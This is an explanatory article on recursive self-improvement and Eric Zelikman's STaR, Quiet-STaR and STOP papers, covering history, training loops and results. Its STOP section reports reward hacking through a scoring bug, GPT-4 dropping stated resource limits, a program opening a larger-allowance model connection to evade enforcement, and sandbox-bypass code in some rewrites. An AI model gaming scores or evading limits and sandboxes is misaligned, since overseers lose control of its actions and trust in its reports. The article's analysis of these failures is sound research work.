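# What Eric Zelikman's work implies about recursive self-improvement of AI

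## Recursive self-improvement and Zelikman's three papers

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which a system improves its own ability to improve itself. Researchers have discussed the idea since the 1960s, largely because some expect it to lead to an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI ability that would follow if each round of self-improvement made the next at least as large or as fast. Eric Zelikman, an AI researcher and company founder, is the lead author of STaR (2022), STOP (2023) and Quiet-STaR (2024), three papers that people often cite when they ask whether today's language models can do anything like this.

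### Weights and scaffolding

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes which words are likely to come next. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training. Large models have billions of them. During training, an algorithm compares the model's predictions with real text, or scores its answers, and adjusts the weights to make later attempts slightly better. After training, the weights normally stay the same while people use the model.

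Most practical systems surround a language model with scaffolding, which is ordinary code that calls the model, often many times, and combines its outputs. A simple scaffold for a programming task might have the model write ten solutions, run each against a set of tests and return the one that passes the most. Humans typically write this code in a language such as Python, as Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) note in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*.

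A developer can therefore improve such a system by training the model further, which changes its replies to the same requests, or by changing the scaffold, which changes the requests the model receives and what happens to its replies. Changing the scaffold requires no training. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) writes the system as a pair, S = (W, C), where W is the weights and C is the code around them, including prompts, tools and checking programs.

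### Where the idea came from

The statistician I. J. Good (1965) gave the argument its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He imagined a machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, spells out the repetition that Good left implicit, in which one AI creates a second, the second creates a third, and each is better at AI research than the one before.

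"Unquestionably" was too strong. A machine that is slightly better at design might produce a successor that is only very slightly better than itself. The philosopher David Chalmers later made the missing premise explicit. He called it the proportionality thesis, which says that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design the next generation. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, points out that Chalmers's argument for superintelligence assumes this thesis.

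In September 1966 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that a program could not improve itself substantially without a rudimentary understanding of how it solves problems and some ability to recognise an improvement when it found one. Programs at the time could only improve programs much simpler than themselves. Minsky saw no inherent reason for this limit to last, and expected "a rapid evolutionary process" to begin once it ended. Scientific American's *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966* reprints the passage.

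The name "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) came later, and *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings from 2001 and 2007 with defining RSI as growth in a system's ability to improve, rather than better performance at its tasks.

Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) gave the idea a mathematical form. It describes a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, provided that it first proves the rewrite useful. The program starts with an ordinary problem-solving routine and a second routine that searches for proofs. It also contains axioms, which are formal statements describing the hardware, the rewards that define success, whatever the designer knows about the environment, and the starting code. The search routine generates candidate rewrites, each paired with an attempted proof that making the rewrite now would bring more expected reward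 than leaving the code alone. When a proof succeeds, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace even the search routine. Leaving the code alone would include continuing the search, so the proof must also show that waiting for a better rewrite would not bring more expected reward.

Because of this strict standard, a Gödel machine must pass over some rewrites that would help it, even with unlimited computing power. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements that it cannot prove. With limited time and memory, the machine must also pass over any rewrite whose proof it cannot find. Twelve years after Schmidhuber's paper, Yampolskiy still described RSI as purely theoretical, with no working software.

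Authors disagree about how broadly to define recursive self-improvement (RSI). Ord applies the term to any loop in which AI helps to build better AI, even if humans do almost all of the work and the gains soon stop. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) likewise uses it for AI that speeds up its own research and development. Yampolskiy's definition is much stricter, requiring that the system get "better at getting better" and that its improvements become more substantial with time. That last condition makes much of the explosion part of the definition. It seems more useful to count a system as recursively self-improving even if its gains later stall, because this leaves open whether RSI leads to an explosion.

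RSI can also involve more than a single AI editing its own files. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes loops that run through AI agents, human researchers, automated tests and computing infrastructure together. It cautions that AI doing a larger share of the work does not by itself demonstrate a sustained process.

### Four questions to ask of any claimed case

Claims of recursive self-improvement differ a great deal in what they assert. Four questions help to sort them:

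1. What is changed?
2. Does the changed thing carry out the next round?
3. What judges success?
4. Do the gains shrink, hold or grow from round to round?

A system might change a single answer, its scaffolding, its weights or the test that scores it. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026), which examines 114 studies of self-improving systems, separates corrections that affect only the current task from changes that the system retains for later tasks. Only retained changes can build on each other. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* assumes that frozen weights set a ceiling on the quality of any scaffold the model can reach, so unbounded improvement would require changing the weights or architecture. The assumption is plausible, but it leaves open how high the ceiling is. The same paper warns against treating frozen weights as evidence that a system will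 level off soon, since the set of programs the system can reach may expand as it runs.

*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) treats whether the changed component carries out the next round of improvement as the defining question of RSI. A chess program with a fixed routine for tuning its opening moves doesn't meet this condition, because the program gets better at chess but the routine gets no better at tuning. Even when a changed component does carry out the next round, it may be no better at the job than its predecessor. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) therefore adopts Duan and colleagues' distinction between structural recursion, in which an inherited revision controls a later round, and effective recursion, in which the revision also produces better successors under comparable budgets and independent assessment.

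Testing for effective recursion requires care because the improvement procedure and the system it works on usually change together. Chen and colleagues give the example of two systems, A and B, where any procedure would improve A by 0.1 points and B by 0.8. A researcher who tests an early procedure on A and a later one on B will see the gain rise by 0.7 points, even though the procedures are equally good. Researchers can avoid this problem by giving both procedures the same starting system and budget, then comparing what they produce. Of the 26 studies in the sample that claimed a better improvement procedure, only 4 did this.

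Schmidhuber's machine relies on proof to judge success, while practical systems rely on scores, which may come from software tests, known answers or another model's opinion. These scores contain noise, and Chen and colleagues calculate how much apparent improvement noise alone can produce. If a system tries 99 changes, none of which helps, and keeps every change that beats the best score so far, it will keep about four on average, provided the errors are independent. If the errors also follow a normal distribution, the reported score will rise by about two and a half times their standard deviation. An unbiased check on tasks not used in the selection would show an average gain of zero.

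However, new tasks do not correct for a biased judge if the final check has the same bias. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model's own judge accepted more and more of the model's outputs, although their accuracy, measured against hidden answers, did not change.

### Why later gains decide whether there is an explosion

A system could keep its changes, use them to carry out the next round of self-improvement, and pass a fair test every time without coming close to an intelligence explosion. Suppose the first round adds 10 points to the system's ability, on some agreed scale, and each later round adds half as much as the one before. The gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and after n rounds they total 20 × (1 − 1/2ⁿ), which approaches 20 but never reaches it. Every round still improves the system, but the later gains are too small to notice. If every round adds 10 points, or if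 the gains grow, there is no such ceiling.

| Rounds completed | Total if each gain is half the last | Total if each gain is 10 | Total if each gain is 1.5 times the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 30 | 47.5 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 50 | 131.9 |
| 10 | 19.98 | 100 | 1,133.3 |

*Invented figures, in points of ability.*

Walsh (2016) makes the same point in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*. If each generation improves by only half as much as the last, the system never more than doubles its intelligence. Yampolskiy gives the example of a program that makes other programs run faster. Someone who applies it to its own code might gain 20 percent the first time, 3 percent the second, and nothing after a few more rounds.

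Walsh also had a reason to expect the gains to shrink. Skill at a task differs from skill at improving. For example, deep learning had by then made computers much better at recognising speech without making deep learning itself any better. That observation is now dated; Ord lists cases in which AI has found better training algorithms, designed a more efficient method of matrix multiplication and helped to write the code for new AI systems. These cases show that AI can contribute to AI research, but not how large the next gain will be.

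Economists describe the obstacle as ideas getting harder to find, so each improvement takes more research effort than the last. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this effect together with an opposing one, in which better AI supplies more research capacity. The outcome depends on which effect is stronger. The model combines them into a single number for the returns to research, and an explosion occurs in the model if and only if that number is greater than 1.

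Gains that halve each round add up to a limited total, but shrinking gains do not always imply a ceiling. If the gain in each round is 10 points divided by the round number (10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and so on), the total eventually passes any level, although it takes more than 12,000 rounds to reach 100 points.

The example also ignores how long each round takes. Constant gains of 10 points produce only steady progress if every round takes a year. Ord shows that the length of a round can matter more than the size of the gain. If the first round takes two years and each later round takes half as long as the one before, any number of rounds fits within four years, so even constant gains would exceed every finite level in that time. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that rounds could keep getting shorter indefinitely, since training a model or making a chip takes some minimum time. Growth could still be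 extremely fast before it reached that limit.

### Zelikman and the three papers

Zelikman earned a bachelor's degree in symbolic systems at Stanford University in 2020 and began a doctorate in computer science there in 2021, advised by Nick Haber and Noah Goodman. According to his website, he went on leave from the doctorate in March 2024 to join xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. There he worked on training data for the language model Grok 2, then started and scaled up the reinforcement learning (training by reward) that taught Grok 3 to reason, and later built methods for training Grok 4 as an agent. He left in September 2025 to co-found humans&, where he is chief executive. The company says it wants AI to empower people instead of replacing them. Reuters reported on its first large funding round in *AI startup Humans& raises $480 million at $4.5 billion valuation* (2026).

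Zelikman worked on all three papers as a doctoral student. STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner, 2022) changes a model's weights by training it on reasoning that it wrote itself. STOP (Self-Taught Optimizer, 2023) keeps the weights fixed and has a model rewrite its scaffolding, the program that calls it. Quiet-STaR (2024), like STaR, changes the weights, but it trains a model to produce reasoning that helps it predict ordinary text.

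## STaR and Quiet-STaR: training a model on its own reasoning

Language models often answer hard questions better when they first write out their reasoning, called a rationale. In 2022, developers had two main ways to get a model to do this. They could train it on thousands of human-written rationales, which was expensive, or put a few worked examples in the prompt, which was cheap but usually less accurate than training the model on answers alone. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) showed how a model could use a handful of examples to generate a large training set of rationales for itself.

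### The STaR loop

STaR starts with a trained language model, a large set of questions with known answers, and about ten examples that include a rationale. Each round has five steps:

1. The current model reads the examples, then writes a rationale and an answer for every question.
2. A program keeps the rationales that led to the known answer.
3. For each question the model got wrong, the program adds the correct answer to the prompt as a hint, and the model writes a new rationale.
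4. The program keeps the new rationales that end in the correct answer and removes the hints, as if the model had worked unaided.
5. The training algorithm adjusts a fresh copy of the original model to make the kept rationales and answers more likely.

The resulting model writes the rationales for the next round, and the loop runs until accuracy levels off.

Without the hints, a question that the model never gets right adds nothing to the training set, so progress ends once the model stops solving new questions. When the researchers taught a model to add, it learned several lengths of number at once with hints, but without them it generally had to become good at one length before it made progress on the next.

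Step 5 uses a fresh copy to avoid overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples too closely and does worse on new ones. The previous round's model therefore influences the new one only through the text it generated, not through its weights.

STaR is also an approximate form of reinforcement learning. Suppose the reward is 1 when the model's answer ŷ matches the known answer y, and 0 otherwise. For a question x and a rationale r, the direction in which to move the weights to raise the expected reward is

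∇J = E[ 1(ŷ = y) × ∇ log p(r, ŷ | x) ]

Here E is an average over the model's possible attempts, and ∇ log p is the direction to change the model's weights to make a given attempt more likely. The term 1(ŷ = y) is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so wrong answers contribute nothing. This expression is a policy gradient. STaR approximates it by generating one attempt per question, always picking the most likely next word, and by taking several training steps on the same batch of attempts.

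### Results with GPT-J

STaR tested its method on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, using CommonsenseQA (five-choice questions about everyday situations), GSM8K (school maths word problems), and addition of numbers with up to five digits.

| Test | GPT-J trained on answers alone | GPT-J trained with STaR |
|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 60.0% | 72.5% |
| GSM8K | 5.8% | 10.7% |
| Addition | 76.3% | 89.5% |

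On CommonsenseQA, STaR brought GPT-J almost level with a GPT-3 model 30 times larger, which scored 73.0% after training on answers alone. Hints added 3.7 points to STaR's score on CommonsenseQA but only 0.6 points on GSM8K. GPT-J reached its addition score after 16 rounds. It got fewer than 1% of two-digit sums right before training and 32% after one round with hints.

These scores are now of historical interest. *EPICAR* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen-3-8B, a model of similar size, scored 85.9% on GSM8K before any STaR training.

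The loop also needs a starting model that sometimes succeeds. GPT-2, an older and weaker model, could not get started even on addition.

### What the answer filter lets through

STaR's filter checks only the final answer, not the reasoning. This works well for addition, where a mistake in the working nearly always produces a wrong sum, but less well for multiple-choice questions. On 1,000 questions with five choices each, a model that guessed blindly would be right about 200 times, and the filter would keep all 200 rationales, whatever they contained. On 1,000 yes-or-no questions, it would keep about 500.

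A model that can solve some of the questions still has this problem. Suppose it reasons soundly to the right answer on 400 questions and guesses on the other 600. The filter keeps about 520 rationales, and about 120 of them, nearly a quarter, come from lucky guesses.

Zelikman and colleagues found many rationales of this kind. One question described a squirrel running home and asked where a small dog was likely to be barking. The model wrote that squirrels are not small dogs, so the answer was "tree", which was correct. In some runs the researchers included hints in the training examples, and the model learned to copy the hint even when its rationale supported another answer. Once, its rationale supported "airport", but it answered "train station", the hinted answer. On GSM8K, when the model's solution had far fewer steps than the human one, it had typically reached the right number by accident.

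Collecting more varied attempts worsened the results because more of the correct answers came from bad reasoning. In the addition experiments, the model's written reasoning became meaningless and the model stopped improving.

Even so, the rationales seem to have improved on average. The researchers took questions that GPT-J answered correctly both before and after STaR and asked 20 people to rank the rationales. They were 30% more likely to rank the STaR rationale above the earlier one. The study was small and preliminary, and it measured how convincing readers found the rationales, which is only a rough guide to whether they were sound.

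### Quiet-STaR: learning from ordinary text

STaR can learn only from questions with recorded answers. Other researchers tried treating the most common answer among a model's own attempts as correct, which worked but reached a lower final accuracy. *Quiet-STaR* (Zelikman, Harik and colleagues, 2024) replaced the answers with ordinary text. Writers leave a lot unstated, such as the steps between two lines of a proof. A model that works out the missing steps should be better at predicting the next line.

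Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, Quiet-STaR has the model write several short rationales, called thoughts, after every token in a passage. The model then predicts the next few tokens both with and without each thought, and a small added network sets how much each prediction counts. The reward for thought j is

r_j = log p_j − log p̄

where p_j is the probability that the combined prediction gives to the text that really follows, and p̄ is the average of this probability over all the thoughts at that point. For example, if two thoughts give the real text probabilities of 0.08 and 0.02, the average is 0.05. The first thought earns a reward of about 0.47 and the second about −0.92. Training makes the first kind of thought more likely. The researchers dropped negative rewards because this made training more stable, so the second thought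 has no effect, much like a wrong answer in STaR.

Quiet-STaR trained Mistral 7B, an open model with about 7 billion weights, on web pages rich in mathematics. The model's score rose from 5.9% to 10.9% on GSM8K and from 36.3% to 47.2% on CommonsenseQA, without training on either test. Longer thoughts gave larger gains. Training on general web pages raised the scores less, to 8.1% and 42.6%.

The GSM8K scores are low partly because the model had to answer without writing out its working. When the original Mistral model wrote out eight solutions per problem and the researchers took the most common answer, it scored 40.6% on a sample of 128 problems. Quiet-STaR raised that score to 47.7%. The hidden thoughts therefore helped when combined with written reasoning, but worked poorly as a replacement for it.

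The thoughts barely improved the model's predictions when averaged over all tokens. They helped mainly with difficult tokens, such as the name of a relevant theorem or the start of the next step in a proof. Since the model writes a thought after every token, most of the extra computation achieves little. Several training curves also rose and then fell. Zelikman and colleagues suspect that the role of the thoughts changed over time, because nothing in the training tied them to the two tests.

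Quiet-STaR scores a model's thoughts against text that people wrote, which is far more plentiful than questions with recorded answers. But it rewards a thought for helping to predict what the writer put next, whether or not the writer was right. If a page contains an error, a thought that leads to the error will score better than one that corrects it.

### Self-training and overconfidence

The usual way to train reasoning models today, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, closely resembles STaR. As in STaR, the model writes a rationale and a program checks the answer. But training continues from the latest weights instead of restarting, and it also makes attempts that led to wrong answers less likely. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) describes this method as standard but limited to tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and competitive programming, and proposes learning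 from demonstrations instead.

A model that trains only on its successes might become overconfident. To test this, Yeom and colleagues trained six models with 1 to 8 billion weights on competition mathematics problems, using three rounds of STaR. After each answer, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and used the probability of "yes" as its confidence. They measured calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. If a model is 90% confident in a group of answers and 60% of them are right, the gap for that group is 0.3.

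For Qwen-3-4B, calibration error rose from 0.093 to 0.273, while accuracy improved only from 40.7% to 43.2%. For Qwen-3-8B, the error fell slightly, from 0.196 to 0.179, and for the three Llama models it hardly changed. Only one of the six models became much worse on this measure, although Yeom and colleagues describe the worsening of calibration as consistent. The changes in accuracy were modest too, ranging from a loss of 3.3 points to a gain of 3.7.

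The proposed remedy, EpiCaR, also uses the wrong attempts, by training the model to label its own answers as right or wrong. Compared with STaR, it cut calibration error to 0.137 for Qwen-3-4B and 0.131 for Qwen-3-8B, but raised it from 0.124 to 0.297 for the smallest Qwen model.

### New abilities or more reliable ones?

If this kind of training only makes a model more reliable at what it can already do, repeating it will eventually stop helping. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested whether this is the case by giving models many attempts at each problem. They measured pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of solving the problem in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A model with a 1% chance of solving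 a problem on one attempt therefore has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

The models trained by reinforcement learning did better than the originals on a single attempt, but the originals overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more problems in 128 attempts than its trained version did. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this, because when the researchers read the original model's rationales for 25 hard GSM8K problems it had solved, they found at least one sound rationale for 24 of them.

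Yue and colleagues concluded that current reinforcement learning makes models better at finding solutions they could already produce, but narrows the range of problems they can solve. Training on a stronger model's reasoning widened that range. They left open whether better exploration or longer training could also widen it.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) disputes this conclusion. It introduces a version of pass@k that takes the reasoning into account, and argues that the training does promote correct reasoning.

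Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that a model can gain new abilities even while its pass@256 falls. Training typically samples eight attempts per problem. If one succeeds, the model can probably already solve that problem in 256 attempts, so further training on it cannot raise pass@256 by much. But that training can make the model's attempts more alike, so that it no longer solves some other problems. In their experiments with a model of 7 billion weights, some problems that the original had failed 256 times became solvable, but more became unsolvable.

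Part of that gain may be chance. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has about a three in four chance of failing 256 times in a row. The researchers' second experiment is therefore more persuasive. They trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, and pass@256 rose above the original model's level on difficult benchmarks. There were no successes to reinforce, so the training could only lower the probability of the failed attempts, which STaR discards.

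The gains were small, though. A refined version of the method matched or beat the original model's pass@256 on four benchmarks, but on three of them the improvement was 0.4 points or less. On the fourth, AIME 2025, the score rose by 10 points, or three of the 30 problems.

Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, agree with Yue and colleagues, but their results are ambiguous. During training, a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy on single attempts at GSM8K rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. Its pass@256 also rose, from 94.5% to 96.9%, which would count as a wider range of solvable problems on Yue and colleagues' measure. But the sample had only 128 problems, so the pass@256 gain is a difference of three problems.

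A model might also gain abilities by combining skills it already has. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training on solvable sub-tasks can enable a model to solve complex problems that it could not solve before. Greater reliability on short steps can look like a new ability on long tasks. If a task has 50 steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, it completes the task about 0.5% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds about 60% of the time.

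There is evidence that this has limits. In an experiment in *Select and Improve* (2026), a model trained on examples that chained two sub-problems learned to solve chains of three to five through reinforcement learning. Without those examples, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, even though the model could solve the sub-problems separately. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) similarly reports that trained models could handle variants they had rarely solved before, but their accuracy stayed near zero on problems that needed a different kind of solution.

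Overall, reinforcement learning seems able to extend a model's abilities a little, provided the model already has some partial success to build on. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reaches a similar conclusion. The experiments by Yue, Chen, Bangera and their co-authors used models with 1 to 32 billion weights, so they provide little evidence about much larger models trained for much longer.

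### How the two methods answer the four questions

| Question | STaR | Quiet-STaR |
|---|---|---|
| What is changed? | The weights | The weights |
| Does the changed thing carry out the next round? | Partly: the new model writes the next rationales | Partly: the updated model writes the next thoughts |
| What judges success? | Known answers | Human-written text |
| Do the gains shrink, hold or grow? | They shrink until accuracy levels off | Several runs improve, then decline |

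The answer to the second question is only "partly" because the researchers wrote the filter, the rewards and the training algorithm, and neither method changes them. A model trained with STaR may get better at writing training data, but it cannot improve how it is trained on that data.

STaR offers some evidence that later models write better training data. Every round starts from the same original model, so if a later round produces a more accurate one, the new rationales are probably part of the reason. Longer training may be another part, because later rounds ran for more steps. In the addition experiments with hints, the first round had 300 training steps and each later round added 20, so the sixteenth round was twice as long as the first.

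The model may have levelled off because it reached its limit or because it ran out of useful questions. In one addition experiment, Zelikman and colleagues introduced longer numbers around the twentieth round. Accuracy on the original lengths quickly improved, and the model also solved many nine- and ten-digit sums, which it had never seen in training. The model could still improve through the loop, but people had to supply harder problems.

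## STOP: a program that improves itself while the model stays fixed

Because STOP changes only a model's scaffolding, it requires no training, so Zelikman and colleagues could use GPT-4, whose weights OpenAI has not released.

### How STOP works

STOP needs a task with a program to improve, called the solution, and a function that scores it, called the utility. An improver is a second program, which takes a solution and uses a language model to return a better one. The researchers wrote the first improver by hand. This seed improver has three steps:

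1. It puts the solution and a description of the utility into a prompt that asks the model for a better version.
2. It sends the same prompt several times in one batch. The replies differ because the model picks its words partly at random.
3. It scores each program that comes back and returns the best one.

The published settings allow an improver six requests to the model, with up to six replies to each. The seed makes only one request, so it chooses among six candidates.

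An improver is itself a program, so it can also serve as the solution. It then needs a utility that scores improvers, which the paper calls the meta-utility:

û(I) = (1/|D|) × Σ u(I(u, s, L)), summed over every task (u, s) in D

Here I is the improver, L is the language model, and D is a set of |D| tasks, each of which pairs a utility u with a starting solution s. For each task, the improver returns the solution I(u, s, L), and the outer u scores it. If an improver's solutions to five tasks score 0.60, 0.65, 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80, its meta-utility is their mean, 0.70.

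Each round of STOP then follows a single rule:

I_t = I_{t−1}(û, I_{t−1}, L)

The subscript t counts rounds, and I_0 is the seed. I_{t−1} appears twice because it is both the program that runs (outside the brackets) and the text to improve (inside them). The meta-utility û takes the place of an ordinary utility. In the first round, the seed sends its own code to GPT-4, gets back six rewrites, tries each one on the tasks and returns the best as I_1. In the second round, I_1 tries to improve its own code using whatever search method it contains.

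GPT-4's input describes the meta-utility as an average over tasks but doesn't include the tasks themselves, so GPT-4 cannot raise the score by writing a task's answer into the improver.

A round of STOP took about 3,000 calls to GPT-4, because STOP scores each rewrite by running it as an improver on every task, and each run makes its own calls to the model.

### Scoring improvers by a proxy

The meta-utility measures how well an improver improves ordinary solutions, not how well it improves improvers. Zelikman and colleagues expected an improver that was good at one to be good at the other, since both involve improving code.

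An improver that works on other programs does not always work on its own code. GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model, sometimes wrote improvers that replaced pieces of text at random, with a small probability for each line. This did little harm to a short solution but damaged the improver's own code, which was longer. If each line has a 1% chance of breaking, a 10-line program stays intact 90% of the time and a 50-line program only 61% of the time.

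The paper's appendix describes a more direct measure, though STOP used the proxy, which takes less computation. In the direct measure, a coin is tossed. If it lands heads, the program is scored on ordinary tasks. If it lands tails, the program must first write a successor, and another toss determines how that successor is scored. A program then scores well only if its successors, and their successors, also do well. If heads has probability λ, the process uses 1/λ programs on average, or four when λ is 0.25.

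The appendix also offers a guarantee that a good score on the tasks in D carries over to new tasks of the same kind. With probability at least 1 − δ, the two averages differ by less than

ε = √[ (l × ln|Σ| + ln(1/δ)) / n ]

for every improver of up to l characters, where |Σ| is the number of possible characters and n is the number of tasks. This is reassuring in principle but too weak to help in practice. For improvers of 2,000 characters and an alphabet of 100, it would take more than 900,000 tasks to bring ε down to 0.1. The main experiment used five copies of one task, so the evidence for generalisation has to come from tests.

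### The main test: learning parity with noise

In this task, a program receives 100 labelled strings of ten bits (ones and zeros) and then predicts the labels of 20 new strings. The correct label is 1 if the string has an odd number of ones in a hidden subset of the positions, which is the same for every string, and 0 otherwise. About 5% of the 100 labels are wrong. Guessing would get about 50% of the new labels right.

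The task becomes very hard for long strings, but ten bits allow only 1,024 subsets. A program could try them all and keep the one that agrees with most of the labels. The hard part for GPT-4 was therefore finding a suitable method and writing it correctly, within a time limit.

The researchers ran STOP five times with GPT-4 and tested each round's improver on 50 new instances of the task. The seed improver's mean score was 61%, and the mean rose over one to three rounds of self-improvement. Scores in individual runs could still fall from one round to the next.

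The researchers also tested a simple greedy improver, which makes as many calls as the budget allows, keeps the best result and starts again from there. It scored 64.2%, about three points above the seed's 61%, where GPT-4's curve starts. The seed leaves five of its six requests unused, so the greedy score is a fairer standard. An improver has to beat 64.2% before its score is evidence of a better search method, since a smaller gain could come from using the whole budget.

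With weaker models, the program got worse on average. Only three of the 25 runs with GPT-3.5 improved by at least 3%. The mean fell more gradually with Mixtral, an open model, because most of its changes were small and harmless, such as better documentation.

Such declines are possible because the seed returns the best of the new programs without comparing them with the original. Even if all six are worse, one still replaces it. With GPT-3.5, STOP sometimes selected an improver that accidentally returned its input unchanged. That improver could score higher than alternatives that made programs worse, but it also ended further progress.

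GPT-3.5 started with a higher score than GPT-4, at 65%. Zelikman and colleagues attribute this mainly to GPT-4's solutions being more ambitious and so timing out more often. Some trained a neural network for a thousand passes over the data. So a model's skill at solving the task was a poor predictor of whether it could improve its own scaffold.

### Does the improvement carry over to other tasks?

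The researchers took one of the better improvers, produced by four rounds of STOP on the parity task, and tested it unchanged on five new tasks.

| Task | Starting solution | With the seed improver | With the later improver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3SAT: find true/false values that satisfy a list of conditions | 0% | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Parity without noise | 50.0% | 59.3% | 81.7% |
| Maxcut: split a network in two, cutting the heaviest links | 0% | 58.7% | 74.2% |
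| String grid distance: build a string at a given distance from another | 43.9% | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Quadratic assignment: match facilities to locations | 20.4% | 20.6% | 22.1% |

The later improver scored higher on all five, though by only 1.5 points on quadratic assignment. These figures come from one improver chosen for its good results, so they do not show what a typical run would produce.

Its code also suggests that part of the gain comes from having more candidates to choose from. The seed requests one batch, while the later improver requests three of the same size. With six replies per batch, the later improver chooses among 18 programs instead of 6.

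The extra candidates could explain a little more than half of the rise on 3SAT from 21.2% to 75.1%. This rough estimate assumes that every candidate either solves everything or fails completely. If the best of six succeeds 21.2% of the time, the best of 18 would succeed 1 − (1 − 0.212)³ of the time, or about 51%. The same reasoning for parity without noise, starting from 50%, predicts about 73%, against a measured 81.7%. These estimates are inferences from the code, because the paper reports no test that gives both improvers the same number of candidates.

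The rest of the gain may come from the other changes. The later improver sets a different temperature for each batch, which controls how random the model's replies are, and prompts the model for solutions that focus on different aspects of the problem. It also contains a line meant to adjust the temperatures according to the scores, but the line has no effect because Python fixes the three values when the loop begins. Selection kept the line anyway because it tests only the whole program's score.

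Other rewrites were more inventive. GPT-4 most often proposed beam search, which keeps several of the best candidates and develops each further. It also proposed improving a program one function at a time, and simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse candidate to escape a dead end. The GPT-4 version in these experiments had training data up to September 2021, before researchers published Tree of Thoughts, a well-known scaffold that resembles beam search. The search methods were old, so GPT-4's contribution was to apply them to calls to a language model. It often applied them badly. Many of its genetic algorithms, which should combine and vary good solutions, changed random characters in the code and would almost never have produced a working program.

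### Reward hacking and ignored limits

Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in a measure to score well without doing what the measure was meant to reward. In an early version of the parity experiment, one program achieved an "accuracy" of more than 1000%. The scoring code divided the number of predictions that matched the labels by the number of labels, but did not check the shape of the list of predictions.

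The following reconstruction fits the paper's description, though the paper does not show the arithmetic. Suppose the program returned its 20 predictions as a column, while the 20 labels formed a row. NumPy, the Python library that made the comparison, would then compare every prediction with every label, for a total of 400 pairs. About half would match, and dividing those 200 or so matches by 20 labels gives about 10, or 1000%.

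Besides inflating the score, this bug can rank a useless program above a perfect one. Suppose 12 of the labels are 1 and 8 are 0. A perfect set of predictions in the wrong shape would produce 12 × 12 + 8 × 8 = 208 matches, or 1040%. A program that answered 1 every time would produce 20 × 12 = 240 matches, or 1200%. The published scoring code flattens both lists before comparing them, which would prevent this error.

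Limits on resources failed in a similar way. Each improver had a limited number of calls to the model and to the utility. When the researchers stated these limits without strictly enforcing them, most of the early programs stayed within them. But the programs that exceeded the limits scored better, so STOP selected them. GPT-4 also tended to drop the written limits when it revised the improver, describing this as simplification. At least one program tried to get around enforcement by creating a new connection to the model with a larger allowance.

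The researchers also had each model generate 10,000 rewrites of the seed. They searched the text of these rewrites, without running any of them, for signs of code that would bypass a sandbox (a restricted environment for running untrusted programs). They found such signs in 0.42% of GPT-4's rewrites and 0.12% of GPT-3.5's.

The budget result shows the effect of selection, while the sandbox rates describe single outputs before any selection. If breaking a limit raises the score, a rare violation can become the starting point for every later round, even if the model left the limit out by accident. At a rate of 0.42%, a batch of six independent candidates would contain at least one sandbox violation about 2.5% of the time, and STOP would keep that program only if it had the best score.

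Neither result establishes that the model intended to escape control. A text search cannot show what a program would do, and some of the flagged code might never run. Zelikman and colleagues found no mention of anything malicious in the model's comments, which gave reasons such as efficiency, and they note that a model's "intent" is ill-defined. The comments are weak evidence either way, since a model's stated reason may not be what produced the code. Regardless of intent, limits have to be enforced outside the program that the model is allowed to rewrite.

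### The Darwin Gödel Machine

STOP keeps one improver at a time, so a bad round can spoil all the later ones. It also relies on the assumption that skill at the chosen tasks reflects skill at self-improvement. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, addressed both problems. Their system starts with a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to read, edit and run code. In each round:

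1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
2. The parent examines records of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code.
3. The system tests the new agent on programming problems and archives it if it can still edit code.

Unlike Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, it tests each change instead of proving that it will help. An agent that scores badly can stay in the archive and lead to a better one later. The best agent's line of descent included two dips in score. Because the test and the self-modification are both programming tasks, the score should be a closer proxy for the ability to self-modify than STOP's is.

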